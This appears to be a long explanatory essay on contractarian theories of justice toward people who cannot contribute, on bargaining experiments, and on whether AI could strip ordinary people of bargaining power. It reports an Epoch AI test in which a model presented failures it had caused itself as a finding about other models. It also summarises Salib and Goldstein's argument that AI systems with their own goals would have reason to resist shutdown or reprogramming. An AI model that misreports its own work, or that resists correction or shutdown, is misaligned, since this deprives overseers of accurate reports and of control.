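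None of this shows that a society must always choose the scheme that includes the most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a city that spends most of its arts budget on a concert hall instead of an art museum. The decision disadvantages people who cannot hear, but whether it is unjust depends partly on what the museum would have cost and what other art they can enjoy. Similarly, a literate economy may produce medicines that Edith needs, and she might not want her neighbours to give up that economy. She could still reasonably ask for part of what they gain by arranging the work without her.

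In *The Morality of Inclusion*, Allen Buchanan (1993) asks the same question about whole countries. He was writing as states broke up, new economies replaced state socialism, and some rich regions could leave poorer ones behind. He asked what general obligations people have to include others in their states or economies when those others would benefit. He argues that, on grounds of self-interest, people need to include only those who are useful to them. Even Hobbes's law that people should give up their right to all things when others will do the same covers only those whose cooperation they need for security and a comfortable life.

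He adds that people who have cooperated for a long time may acquire a special obligation not to stop suddenly, without compensation or help with the transition. This obligation would protect a worker whose employer no longer needed him, but not someone like Edith who had never had a job. It is also a moral obligation, and the employer might have no selfish reason to honour it.

Allen Buchanan contrasts theories based on contribution with *subject-centred* theories, in which a person's basic claims rest on her needs or on capacities other than the power to help or harm. Dora has claims under most such theories, but not necessarily all. A utilitarian who recognises rights only when this maximises total welfare might deny them to some severely disabled people.

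### How Rawls can include dependent people

Rawls seems unlikely to leave Dora out, since he rejected bargaining as a test of justice, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". In his theory, people have claims because they are persons, able to understand justice and form their own idea of a good life. Yet he also adopted Hume's condition that people must be roughly equal in power, which seems to make their claims depend on their abilities.

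Stark argues that Rawls's theory does not need the condition, because strong people refuse to cooperate with weak people only if they know that they are strong, and nobody behind the veil of ignorance knows their own strength.

In his later book *Political Liberalism*, Rawls left the condition out of his account of the circumstances of justice and assumed that all citizens can cooperate fully over a complete life. Stark interprets this assumption as covering children who will work later and old people who have already worked, but not people who could not take part even if society made every accommodation that current technology allows, such as some people with severe brain injuries. Barry found it "quite bizarre" that such people should pose a special difficulty for Rawls, who thought that nobody should be worse off merely because of bad luck in the distribution of natural abilities.

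Stark reconciles the two sides of Rawls's theory by distinguishing two senses of mutual advantage. In the strict sense, all contributors benefit and nobody else does. The relaxed sense also allows other people to benefit. An arrangement in which Agnes and Bert feed Dora from their surplus is mutually advantageous only in the relaxed sense.

Gauthier's bargainers insist on the strict sense. On Stark's reading, Rawls needs that sense only for his difference principle, which allows inequalities of wealth only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. By assuming that everyone is a contributor, he restricts this principle to contributors and leaves open what society owes to non-contributors. Hume's idea of reciprocity then applies among people who can cooperate, but those who cannot still have claims of justice because they are persons.

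Stark thinks contribution matters because people who help to produce something deserve protection from exploitation. Others should not use a woman's affection for them to get her work without giving anything in return. But her claim to a return does not take away the claims of people who cannot work, or mean that the most talented should get the most. A truck driver and a day-care worker cannot demand more pay merely because of the talents they were born with, but a severely disabled person can cite her inability to work as a reason for help.

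Rawls defended his assumption as a way of settling the simplest case first. Stark objects that if only contributors have representatives behind the veil of ignorance, those representatives will design institutions for everybody without anyone having shown that these are acceptable to people who cannot contribute. The philosopher Eva Kittay concludes that a theory of justice must deal with dependency from the beginning. Stark would rather have separate principles for the two groups, because contributors mainly need protection from exploitation, while people who depend on others mainly need protection from neglect and loss of standing. She treats Rawls's theory as one part of a theory of justice and accepts that adding the other part might require drastic changes to the first.

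Stark's *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* (2007) had already offered a proposal for the missing part. Rawls's parties choose basic principles first and a constitution later. Stark would drop the assumption that everyone cooperates fully at the constitutional stage, when the parties decide on a minimum that society will guarantee everyone. Since they might turn out to be unable to cooperate, they would choose a high and comprehensive minimum.

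*An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice* credits Stark with taking Rawls's reasons for the assumption seriously, but finds that her proposal does not fully include these people. Cook objects more generally to theories that include some people on different terms from the rest, because this gives those people an unequal status. The objection seems stronger for Edith than for Dora, because Edith could work, and a guaranteed supply of grain might give her neighbours an excuse never to change how they run the farm.

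Stark's reading also fails to cover human beings who lack the mental capacities that Rawls requires of persons. She thinks every form of liberalism shares this difficulty, since liberals want to justify rules to the people who live under them. As Stark points out in the earlier article, it does not follow that human beings without these capacities have no claims of justice, but a theorist has to find another basis for those claims.

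### Gauthier's last account

In a later paper, *A Society of Individuals* (*Dialogue*, 2016), Gauthier requires that interaction be welcome to each party. This rules out slavery, since a slave would rather have nothing to do with his master. But the requirement by itself does little for someone whom others ignore. If Agnes and Bert farm without Edith, she has no interaction with them to welcome or refuse.

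But Gauthier also gives everyone a right to a productive role in society, which they may use but not sell. This restriction is sensible, because a hungry person might otherwise sell her role for a season's food and then have no way to earn a living, while rich people could buy up many other people's roles.

A society can sometimes produce more by keeping some people out of work, as might happen on a large scale if AI systems took over many jobs. Gauthier holds that the rest of society then owes the unemployed compensation, but only up to a limit.

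Edith's case shows why both compensation and a limit make sense. Suppose that under spoken instructions she would receive 2 of the 20 sacks, leaving 18 for Agnes and Bert. If they used written schedules and left Edith out, they would have 23. If they then gave her 2 sacks, she would have as much grain as she would have earned by working, and they would still have 21. They could give her up to 5 without being worse off than if she had worked. So if the baseline is a scheme in which everyone has a role, everyone can gain from leaving Edith unemployed as long as she receives between 2 and 5 sacks.

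The right to a role therefore partly answers Allen Buchanan, because people who choose a scheme must now take account of those it leaves without work. But Edith may want the work as well as the grain, and compensation gives her no say in how the others run the farm.

A right to a productive role does not help Dora, who cannot contribute. For people like her, Gauthier relies partly on their families' affection and other people's compassion. Both are real, but relying on them can leave people like Bert with the whole burden of care.

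Gauthier adds a hypothetical insurance market, a device best known from the work of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under this scheme, taxes and disability support match the insurance people would buy if they did not know whether they would be disabled. Suppose that one person in a hundred is born unable to work and needs 3 sacks a year. The other ninety-nine could provide this by each giving about 0.03 of a sack. Almost anyone who might be that one person would think the insurance well worth that much.

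Agnes, however, knows that she was not born disabled, so she has no selfish reason to insure against it. The insurance scheme enters Gauthier's theory because many reasonable moral views demand some such provision, not because he derives it from a bargain.

### How much Gauthier concedes

Gauthier can appeal to these moral views because he distinguishes two kinds of contractarianism. In *comprehensive contractarianism*, all of morality is based on agreement for mutual advantage, so there is a moral duty to help Dora only if it follows from the agreement. In *political contractarianism*, the agreement justifies only the terms on which people with different moral views live together, and they can bring to it moral convictions that have another source.

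Rawls had made a similar change. Cook explains that Rawls came to think the citizens of a free society would never all regard freedom and equality as the most important goods in life. Rawls therefore limited his agreement to political matters, so that religious and secular citizens could support it for different reasons.

Gauthier's change is a large concession in Dora's case. In 1986 he told readers who disliked his conclusion about disabled people to trust theory over intuition. Thirty years later, he let moral convictions that his theory does not derive help decide what society provides for disabled people. Critics had long argued that mutual advantage could not give Dora a claim, and Gauthier came close to agreeing when he relied on other moral views to justify supporting her.

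Her support also depends on what those views are. If most people in a society thought they owed disabled people nothing, Gauthier could reply that this view is not reasonable. But his answer would then depend mostly on what counts as "reasonable", as critics said Barry's theory did.

Gauthier concedes less openly in Edith's case, because a right to a productive role looks like an ordinary term of cooperation. But Agnes and Bert can have 23 sacks if they ignore this right, and at most 21 if Edith must do as well as she would by working. A defender might say that everyone benefits from giving people a place in the economy, because those without one have no reason to obey its rules. This argument works only if the excluded people are numerous or can cause trouble.

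The right to a role therefore seems to rest on the idea that a society must be acceptable to each of its members. This idea is much closer to Barry's view than to a bargain between selfish people. Allen Buchanan, like Vanderschraaf, had already complained that Gauthier brought in moral judgments through the Lockean proviso, which Buchanan called ad hoc.

Gauthier still does not accept Barry's starting point. On his account, being anyone's equal does not by itself give Dora a claim, and mutual benefit remains the test of fair terms among people with productive roles. A political contractarian can also say that he never promised to derive all of morality from self-interest. But Gauthier wrote *Morals by Agreement* for people like a selfish Agnes. She has no reason to accept the later argument for feeding Dora, because it relies on moral views she does not share.

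## How people with power treat people without it in experiments

Gauthier came to rely partly on compassion to provide for people who cannot contribute, and Hume thought humanity would restrain us where justice does not. Economists and psychologists have tested something close to this prediction by giving one person control of some money and varying how much power the others have over the outcome.

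Most of these experiments build on the ultimatum game, in which a responder can refuse a proposer's offer and leave both with nothing. Proposers most often offer half, but they know that responders often refuse small offers, so they may be trying to avoid a refusal as well as being kind. Experimenters can measure kindness separately only if the responder cannot refuse.

### A third person with no say

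Güth and van Damme (1998), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, added a third player with no say in the outcome to the ultimatum game. They recruited 216 undergraduates at Tilburg University, most of them studying economics, who played in groups of three. A proposer divided 120 points among all three players, giving each at least 5. The responder could accept or refuse the division, and if the responder refused, all three got nothing.

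The experimenters varied which shares the responder could see before accepting or vetoing the division. Proposers were generous mainly with the shares the responder could see. When responders saw the whole division, proposers in the later rounds gave them about 40 points and gave the third person about 10. When responders saw only their own share, they got about a third of the points, and the third person's share fell close to the minimum of 5. When responders saw only the third person's share, proposers on average gave them less than they gave the third person.

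The Tilburg responders refused about 7 per cent of proposals, and experienced responders never refused purely for the third person's sake. In Vanderschraaf's game, selfish providers feed Dora because other players punish those who don't. The Tilburg responders could have punished proposers on the third person's behalf, but didn't. However, refusing would also have cost the third person whatever she had been offered, so even a compassionate responder had a reason to accept.

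Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008), in *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, ran a similar three-person game with participants from one or several subject pools and got results consistent with several earlier findings. Experience seems to make people less generous. In Tilburg, proposers gave less as they played more rounds. Gantner and Oexl (2023), in *Respecting entitlements in legislative bargaining*, found that over a third of experienced proposers gave at most 10 per cent of the surplus to partners whose consent they did not need. People who had seen such extreme divisions before were more likely to propose one.

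### Leaving someone out

In Okada and Riedl's (1999) *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, proposers could make an offer to both of the other players or to only one, whereas proposers in Tilburg had to include the third person. A player who was left out got nothing. A pair had between 6.7 and 30 per cent less to divide than all three players together.

If the full group of three has 30 euros, a pair has 28 euros in the mildest case and 21 in the most wasteful. With an equal split, each member of a pair gets 14 or 10.5 euros, compared with 10 in the full group. Two people can therefore gain by excluding the third, even though the third would add as much as 9 euros to the total.

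When pairs had relatively large amounts to divide, proposers chose a pair in a large majority of cases. Okada and Riedl report in the version of the study published in 2005 that up to a third of all participants were left out and earned nothing, which is the maximum possible in this game because each pair excludes one person in three.

Unlike Dora, the excluded players would have added to the surplus. In the mildest case, the third player could have joined for 2 euros without costing the other two anything. But people in such games tend to refuse offers they consider insulting, and proposers expect this, so including a third player costs a proposer more than that player adds. Gauthier's bargaining rule gives small contributors like Clara a small share, but these proposers often gave such players nothing.

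### A little power and none

Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, used a modified ultimatum game to vary how much power responders had over proposers. If a proposer could keep half of his share even after a refusal, for example, the responder would have less power and the proposer could risk a lower offer. If he could keep all of it, the responder would have no power. Proposers offered less as the balance of power shifted towards them, but offered more again when responders were completely powerless.

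In this experiment, people with a little power fared worse than people with none. This conflicts with a simple prediction drawn from Hume's circumstances of justice: if people restrain themselves only as far as others can make them, each loss of power should lead to worse treatment. The psychologists think people see the situation differently when the other person is completely powerless, because they then feel socially responsible for that person. Hume can accommodate this by appealing to humanity, but a theorist who explains all restraint by self-interest cannot.

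The recipients did not expect this generosity. They preferred more power to less, especially when less meant none. Their caution may have been justified, because a more recent experiment did not find the same increase in generosity.

In Gordon and Puurtinen's *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With* (2025), 256 students at a Finnish university played twenty rounds of a game in groups of one proposer and three responders. In each round, the proposer divided 100 points and had to give each responder at least 10. From the third round, responders in most groups could resist by contributing to a common pot, while those in the other groups had no way to resist. The more the responders contributed, the more likely the proposer was to lose his points for that round. The experimenters varied how much responders had to contribute for a good chance of success. Any power the responders had thus came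 from acting together, in the kind of alliance Hobbes had in mind.

| Resistance by responders | Points given to the three responders | Points the proposer kept | Points proposers thought it fair to keep | Points responders thought it fair for the proposer to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impossible** | 51 | 49 | 45 | 32 |
| **Hard** | 52 | 48 | 38 | 34 |
| **Medium** | 63 | 37 | 30 | 36 |
| **Easy** | 66 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

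Proposers gave powerless responders about 21 points more than the rules required, but an equal split would have given them another 24 points. Offers did not rise when resistance became impossible, although Handgraaf's result suggests they would. They also did not fall much below the offers made when resistance was hard. Proposers became more generous as soon as they learned that responders could easily revolt, before anyone had revolted against them.

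The last two columns also show why we should separate what people do from what they owe. Proposers whom nobody could resist thought it fair to keep 45 points, while those who faced an easy revolt thought 30 was fair. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and the sample was too small to detect modest effects. But if they are real, powerful people may sincerely believe they are giving others their due, and believe it partly because nobody can make them give more.

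Some people prefer not to have complete control. In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) let proposers decide whether the other person could reject their offer. Most allowed it, although they could have dictated the division.

### Taking what someone has earned

The participants in these games divided money that the experimenters had provided. People might hesitate more to take Dora's coat or the winter grain of Hume's creatures, because these already belong to someone, at least in the ordinary sense.

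In *Deterring Exploitation* (first circulated in 2024, revised in June 2026), Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira had 328 students in Osaka each earn 1,000 yen, roughly six to nine dollars, by counting digits. Half of them could then take any part of another student's earnings. The victim could respond only by destroying some of their own money to leave less to take. On average, the takers took 54 per cent.

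The experimenters tried two changes. In one version, the powerful student could choose to give money instead of taking it. None of the 40 students in that role gave anything, and on average they took 61 per cent. In another, victims could destroy the taker's own 1,000 yen at no cost to themselves. They often did, but takers still took 59 per cent. The average fell, to 36 per cent, only when the experimenters made both changes. That was clearly lower than in the versions with one change, but it was less certain that it differed from the original version.

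Drouvelis and colleagues think taking looks worse when a person could have given, so takers expect harsher retaliation. They estimate that proposers put about the same weight on the other student's earnings in every version. If so, the takers became more cautious but not kinder. The result also complicates the idea that leverage is enough to protect people. Victims who could retaliate freely lost as much as those who could not, unless the taker could also have given.

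### Leaving something for later groups

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) used a game to test whether people would leave anything for those who come after them. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. The groups never overlap, so the chain of self-interest that Gauthier relied on does not exist, and a selfish player takes 20.

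In the basic version, 68 per cent of people took 10 units or fewer, which was their fair share. But only four of the 18 pools that continued to a second group were still full, two survived to the third, and none to the fourth.

The pool can run out even when most people hold back. Suppose each of the five people has a 68 per cent chance of taking exactly 10 and otherwise takes 20. One person taking 20 is enough to exhaust the pool, and the chance that all five take 10 is only about 15 per cent.

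A compassionate person often has to decide jointly with others who care less. Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, points out that it is unclear whether such joint decisions reflect what each person would prefer. In the Hauser experiment, this depended on the rules for deciding. In another 20 pools, each member proposed an amount and everyone received the middle proposal. All 20 were sustained throughout.

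Under this rule, three restrained people can overrule two greedy ones. On the same assumptions as before, a group of five has about an 81 per cent chance of containing at least three restrained people. With voting, the share who proposed 10 or less also rose to 88 per cent, apparently because people felt reassured that others would not make their sacrifice pointless. At that share, the chance of having at least three restrained people rises to about 99 per cent.

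Many more pools were exhausted when the vote bound only three of the five members than when it bound all five. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted fifteen generations when the vote bound three members, compared with 84 per cent when it bound all five.

Lohse and Waichman (2020) found much the same in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, using laboratory groups of three with €10 for each person. Without voting, only 5 of 17 sequences reached a second group, 2 reached a third and none reached a fourth. They also mention a direct replication of the original experiment with virtually the same result. When members could pay to reduce one another's earnings by up to €6, 10 of 18 sequences reached a second group and 3 reached a fourth. Some people therefore restrain themselves more when their contemporaries can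 punish them, even though only later people gain. This is closer to what Vanderschraaf needs than the behaviour of the Tilburg responders.

*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the voting experiment with 415 online workers. Voting protected the pool even when people knew only roughly how much they could safely take. The paper also reports earlier work in which elected representatives who decided for their voters made cooperation worse.

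Voting protects later groups only if most voters care about them, and how much people care depends on who the later people are. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, sorted 1,393 people into two groups by their taste in paintings. Each then chose between 3,600 points and 2,700 points, knowing that the larger amount would leave a future participant with less. When the future participant belonged to their own group, 58 per cent chose the smaller amount, compared with 49 per cent when they did not know the person's group and 41 per cent when the person belonged to the other group. A second study, in which 1,781 Japanese participants imagined future players who were Japanese or Chinese, found the same pattern.

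A difference of this size could decide a vote. If each of five voters had a 58 per cent chance of choosing the smaller amount, a majority would choose it about 65 per cent of the time. If each had a 41 per cent chance, a majority would choose it about a third of the time. Under the same rules, voters may therefore protect people like themselves out of compassion but fail to protect outsiders.

Self-interest can also help. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players usually cooperated more when they had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool themselves. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021), groups of three made more sustainable choices when the experimenters asked one member to act as a deputy for future people,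 a method that resembles Barry's idea that unborn people could have representatives.

### Small stakes and strangers

The workers in Balmford's study could earn a bonus of at most a dollar. In the first study by Imada and colleagues, the generous choice cost 45 pence, and only one participant in ten was actually paid. Balmford and colleagues note that stake size seems to have little effect on behaviour in such games, and Lohse and Waichman found similar results with larger sums in their laboratory. But even those sums are tiny compared with the cost of supporting someone for life. Small stakes may also make people look more callous than they are, since participants know that nobody will starve if they keep the money.

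Anonymity in these games removes affection like Bert's for Dora, but it also removes the grudges and most of the prejudices that people bring to real dealings. Meeting the person in need does not guarantee compassion. *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008) reports face-to-face conversations in which people with a higher sense of power felt less compassion when the other person described an experience of suffering.

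Many of the participants were university students, and those in Tilburg mostly studied economics, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people. Participants also held power for only an hour or so, usually assigned by chance, over people much like themselves. A proposer can easily imagine having drawn the other role, whereas Agnes knows she will never be Dora. No experiment closely resembles Barry's historical examples, in which people held power for generations and had theories to justify it.

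The experiments give limited support to defenders of exclusion. People give something to those who cannot force them to, but often much less than an equal share. The amount also varies with experience, visibility and group membership, so a person who needs 3 sacks of grain every year could not rely on it.

Even if people were reliably generous, that would not show whether they owed what they gave. A post about the Hauser experiment on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics leaves readers to decide whether providing for the future is a moral responsibility. In Balmford's study, another 316 people joined, read the instructions and then learned that an earlier group had already exhausted their pool. They received a small fee for taking part but no bonus. On a strict mutual-advantage view, the earlier players owed them nothing, but on Barry's view it makes sense to ask whether those players treated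 them unjustly.

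## Whether AI could remove ordinary people's bargaining power

AI could give some people a much greater and more lasting advantage over others than anyone had in those experiments. *AI holders* are the people or organisations that control powerful AI systems. Suppose these systems could do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a human worker, and could also protect AI holders from strikes and revolts. Most other people would then be *dispensable*, because AI holders could replace their work without loss and their resistance would do little harm. Dora has always been in this position, but a healthy, skilled worker could end up in it with their health and skills intact.

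Whether people are dispensable depends on their power and has nothing to do with their worth. Hobbes thought no one could be secure against everyone else because people are too equally vulnerable, but AI could give some people that security.

### Wages and work in late 2026

American workers receive a smaller share of the country's output than at any time since records began in 1947. Their share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. By another measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

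AI did not start the decline in labour's share of output. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, puts the share at 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000, long before today's AI systems existed. The share also does not directly measure bargaining power, since it can fall while pay rises if profits rise faster. A worker's bargaining power depends on what her employer would lose if she left, which national averages do not measure.

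Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers and had increased demand in some sectors. But according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he also saw signs that it may be replacing workers in others, especially younger and less experienced ones. He thought AI might become a cheap commodity that benefits nearly everyone, or enrich the owners of a few companies. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that in the same speech he said the outcome depends partly on workers' bargaining power. If so, workers who lose that power early may be unable to get a share of what AI produces later.

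Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI could do its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised the result as "not yet". The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). One model ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the other models' abilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch ran a second round of tests in November, and that again none of six models met the employee standard.

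As long as somebody has to find and fix the model's mistakes, Epoch still needs people who can do the task, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that its staff have lost 65 per cent of their leverage. Once a model's work is good enough to use unchecked, their leverage over that task may disappear suddenly. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task from the test because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

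Mollick (2026) is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls one of the models Epoch tested in November "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He notes that this definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

Forecasts of when AI will go further differ by decades. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AGI before 2029, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it a 50 per cent chance by 2030. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has said it could take years or even decades. Thousands of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. That survey is old, and forecasters have tended to move their dates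 earlier. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, notes that in 2020 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2043, and in 2025 they expected it in 2033.

Even an accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive would not settle whether people will keep their bargaining power. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work, so people could still have leverage through the remaining work. But many workers could lose their leverage well before AGI arrives if AI learns to do their particular jobs.

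### Contributing and resisting in one formula

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to ask when people would stay at least as well off as they were before AI. Two sides divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy. One side is humanity and the other is AI. But if AI systems remain tools with no goals of their own, Mohseni treats the people who control them as the second side. On that reading, AI holders bargain with everyone else, and three quantities determine what they would be willing to give up:

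- *θ* (theta) is the AI holders' independence, meaning the fraction of their full output that they could produce without anyone else's cooperation. At 0 they could produce nothing, and at 1 they need nobody.
- *γ* (gamma) is the cost that everyone else can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most that the AI holders could produce.
- *x*ₕ is the share of resources that everyone else needs to be as well off as before AI.

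The baseline for *x*ₕ is a no-interaction baseline, since it describes people's lives before AI. People might be much worse off than this if bargaining failed.

Say the AI holders could produce 100 units with all the resources and everyone's cooperation. Without an agreement they would produce 100*θ* and lose 100*γ* in the conflict, which leaves 100(*θ* − *γ*). If they agree to give everyone else a share *x* of the resources, they produce 100(1 − *x*). If they care only about their own output, they prefer the agreement when 1 − *x* is greater than *θ* − *γ*, or

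*x* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

Exchange alone can therefore leave everyone else as well off as before AI only if *x*ₕ is below 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

The formula combines the two kinds of leverage from the village examples. The term 1 − *θ* measures what people contribute, as with the bedridden engineer who alone understands the mill. The term *γ* measures what they can do by resisting, as with the men in the hills who could burn the crops. Mohseni does not call a relationship mutually beneficial if it rests on *γ* alone, because the stronger side would be better off if the weaker side did not exist.

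To calculate *x*ₕ, Mohseni assumes that a share *x* of resources gives people a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), so each extra unit helps them less than the one before. Here *s* is the productivity of resources in their hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They get the same payoff whenever *s* times *x* equals 1, so *x*ₕ is 1/*s*. If AI triples the productivity of resources in human hands, people need only a third of the resources to live as well as before.

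| AI holders' independence (*θ*) | Cost others can impose (*γ*) | Limit on what AI holders would give up (1 − *θ* + *γ*) | Is it above the 1/3 that others need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |

When AI holders are fully independent, only *γ* remains. Everyone else must then either be able to destroy more than a third of what the AI holders could produce or rely on the AI holders to care about them.

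More capable AI does not by itself change 1 − *θ*. If every system became ten times as productive, AI holders would gain ten times as much from other people's cooperation, but they would also have ten times as much without it. Greater capability does reduce *γ*, though, unless people's power to do damage grows too. Losing 10 units to a strike is a serious threat to someone who makes 100 units but a nuisance to someone who makes 1,000.

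A "yes" in the table means only that an acceptable deal exists, and AI holders may still be able to insist on a worse one. If failed talks would leave everyone else with half of what they had before AI, AI holders with overwhelming bargaining power could offer them barely more than that half, even if the AI holders depended on them completely. Mohseni traces one imagined path on which the AI side's independence and bargaining power grow together. On that path, everyone else falls below their pre-AI position when *θ* is about 0.34, although a deal that would protect them remains possible until *θ* reaches 0.67. These figures come from parameters chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not predict when this would happen.

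The model also measures how much AI holders would have to care about other people if they needed nobody, feared nobody and had all the bargaining power. In this case, they maximise a weighted average of their own output and everyone else's welfare, and other people still need a third of the resources. For AI holders to give up that third, the weight on other people's welfare must be nearly half if they can make 1 unit from all the resources, about 0.90 if they can make 10 units, and about 0.99 if they can make 100. The weight rises because the output they give up grows with their productivity, while the benefit to everyone else stays the same.

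The exact weights depend on how one measures output and welfare. The trend also depends on AI holders continuing to value extra output as much as before, which seems doubtful for human beings. A woman who has more than she could ever use gives up very little by sharing it. But a company or government racing against a rival may always want more computing power.

### Many people who can do the same work

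AI holders might depend heavily on human work without needing any particular worker. Suppose they would lose 50 units of output without people to maintain their power lines, and either of two towns could do all the work. Each town had 10 units before AI and would have 4 now without the contract. If one town asks for 20, the other can win the contract by asking for 19. They undercut each other until the price reaches 4, so the winning town is no better off than the losing one, and both are worse off than before AI. The price would be the same if the AI holders stood to lose 500 units.

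Mohseni proves this result for two or more identical suppliers. A party has leverage when it controls something the other side cannot get elsewhere. The towns could gain that control by bargaining together, as trade unions do, and could then ask for nearly 50. Gauthier's limit on claims gives a similar result, because neither town adds anything to the surplus once the other is available.

This matters for proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Such control gives real leverage to whoever has it, but not necessarily to anyone else. In one of Mohseni's calculations, the AI side has its own goals and depends on something that a twentieth of the population controls. This small group doesn't need the AI to give human welfare any weight until *θ* passes 0.92, while everyone else needs a weight of 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5. The gap arises because the calculation assumes that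 everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If they had the same bargaining power and the same amount to lose as the small group, they would need no such weight at *θ* = 0.5 either. But the assumption is plausible for people who can easily replace one another.

Resistance also depends on people acting together, as it did for the responders in the Finnish experiment. Most people who have overthrown a government needed some of its soldiers to change sides or stay at home. Rulers have always relied on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that did these jobs would make rulers less dependent on other people and replace those best placed to resist.

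### Institutions that no longer need workers

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern to whole institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Mohseni summarises their argument, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation would end this reliance. Nobody has to plan the change. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its money comes from a few AI companies, it loses much less by neglecting everyone else.

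Drago and Laine make a related argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Mohseni compares the mechanism to the politics of oil, where states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. On this view, if humans kept control of AI, the problem of making powerful agents care about other people's interests would remain, but those agents would be the people in control.

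The comparison with oil supports only a tendency. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a state did not need them at all.

### Whether people would still have something to sell

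Many economists would object that people can sell their work even when a machine is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can solve 100 design problems or answer 50 letters, while a clerk can solve 1 problem or answer 10 letters. If the clerk answers 10 letters, this frees 12 minutes of the system's time, in which it can solve 20 more problems, so its owner has a reason to hire the clerk. This is the principle of *comparative advantage*, which says that a person should do the work where the system's lead is smallest, leaving the system to do the work where its lead is largest. The economics writer Noah Smith uses this principle to argue that there may still be well-paid jobs for most people, because the total amount of AI is limited.

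But the clerk's hour is worth only the 12 minutes of computing it saves. If the owner can buy another hour of computing for 10 cents, he will pay her at most 2 cents. The economist Restrepo, whose work Mohseni cites, finds that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that would replace human work. Smith himself allows an exception if people can turn energy into more computing, because it could then be profitable to starve human beings and use the energy for AI.

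In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows only that *θ* is below 1, which does not guarantee that people will be as well off as they were before AI. If *θ* is 0.95 and people cannot resist, AI holders will give up at most 5 per cent of the resources, and people who need a third of them will be worse off than before. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, but most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared.

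Salib and Goldstein give a more hopeful account of trade, though they are writing about AI systems with their own goals. Under present law, such a system would be the property of the company that made it. If its goals differed from the company's, the company would have a strong reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system would have a strong reason to resist. The two would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other first, even though both would lose from the conflict.

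A treaty between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would not help, because if one side broke it, the other would not survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People might offer a system computing power in return for a cure for some cancer, and courts could handle it if either side cheated. As such deals multiply, each side has more to lose by attacking the other. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would do much less good on its own, because it would benefit AI systems only at people's expense, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew stronger.

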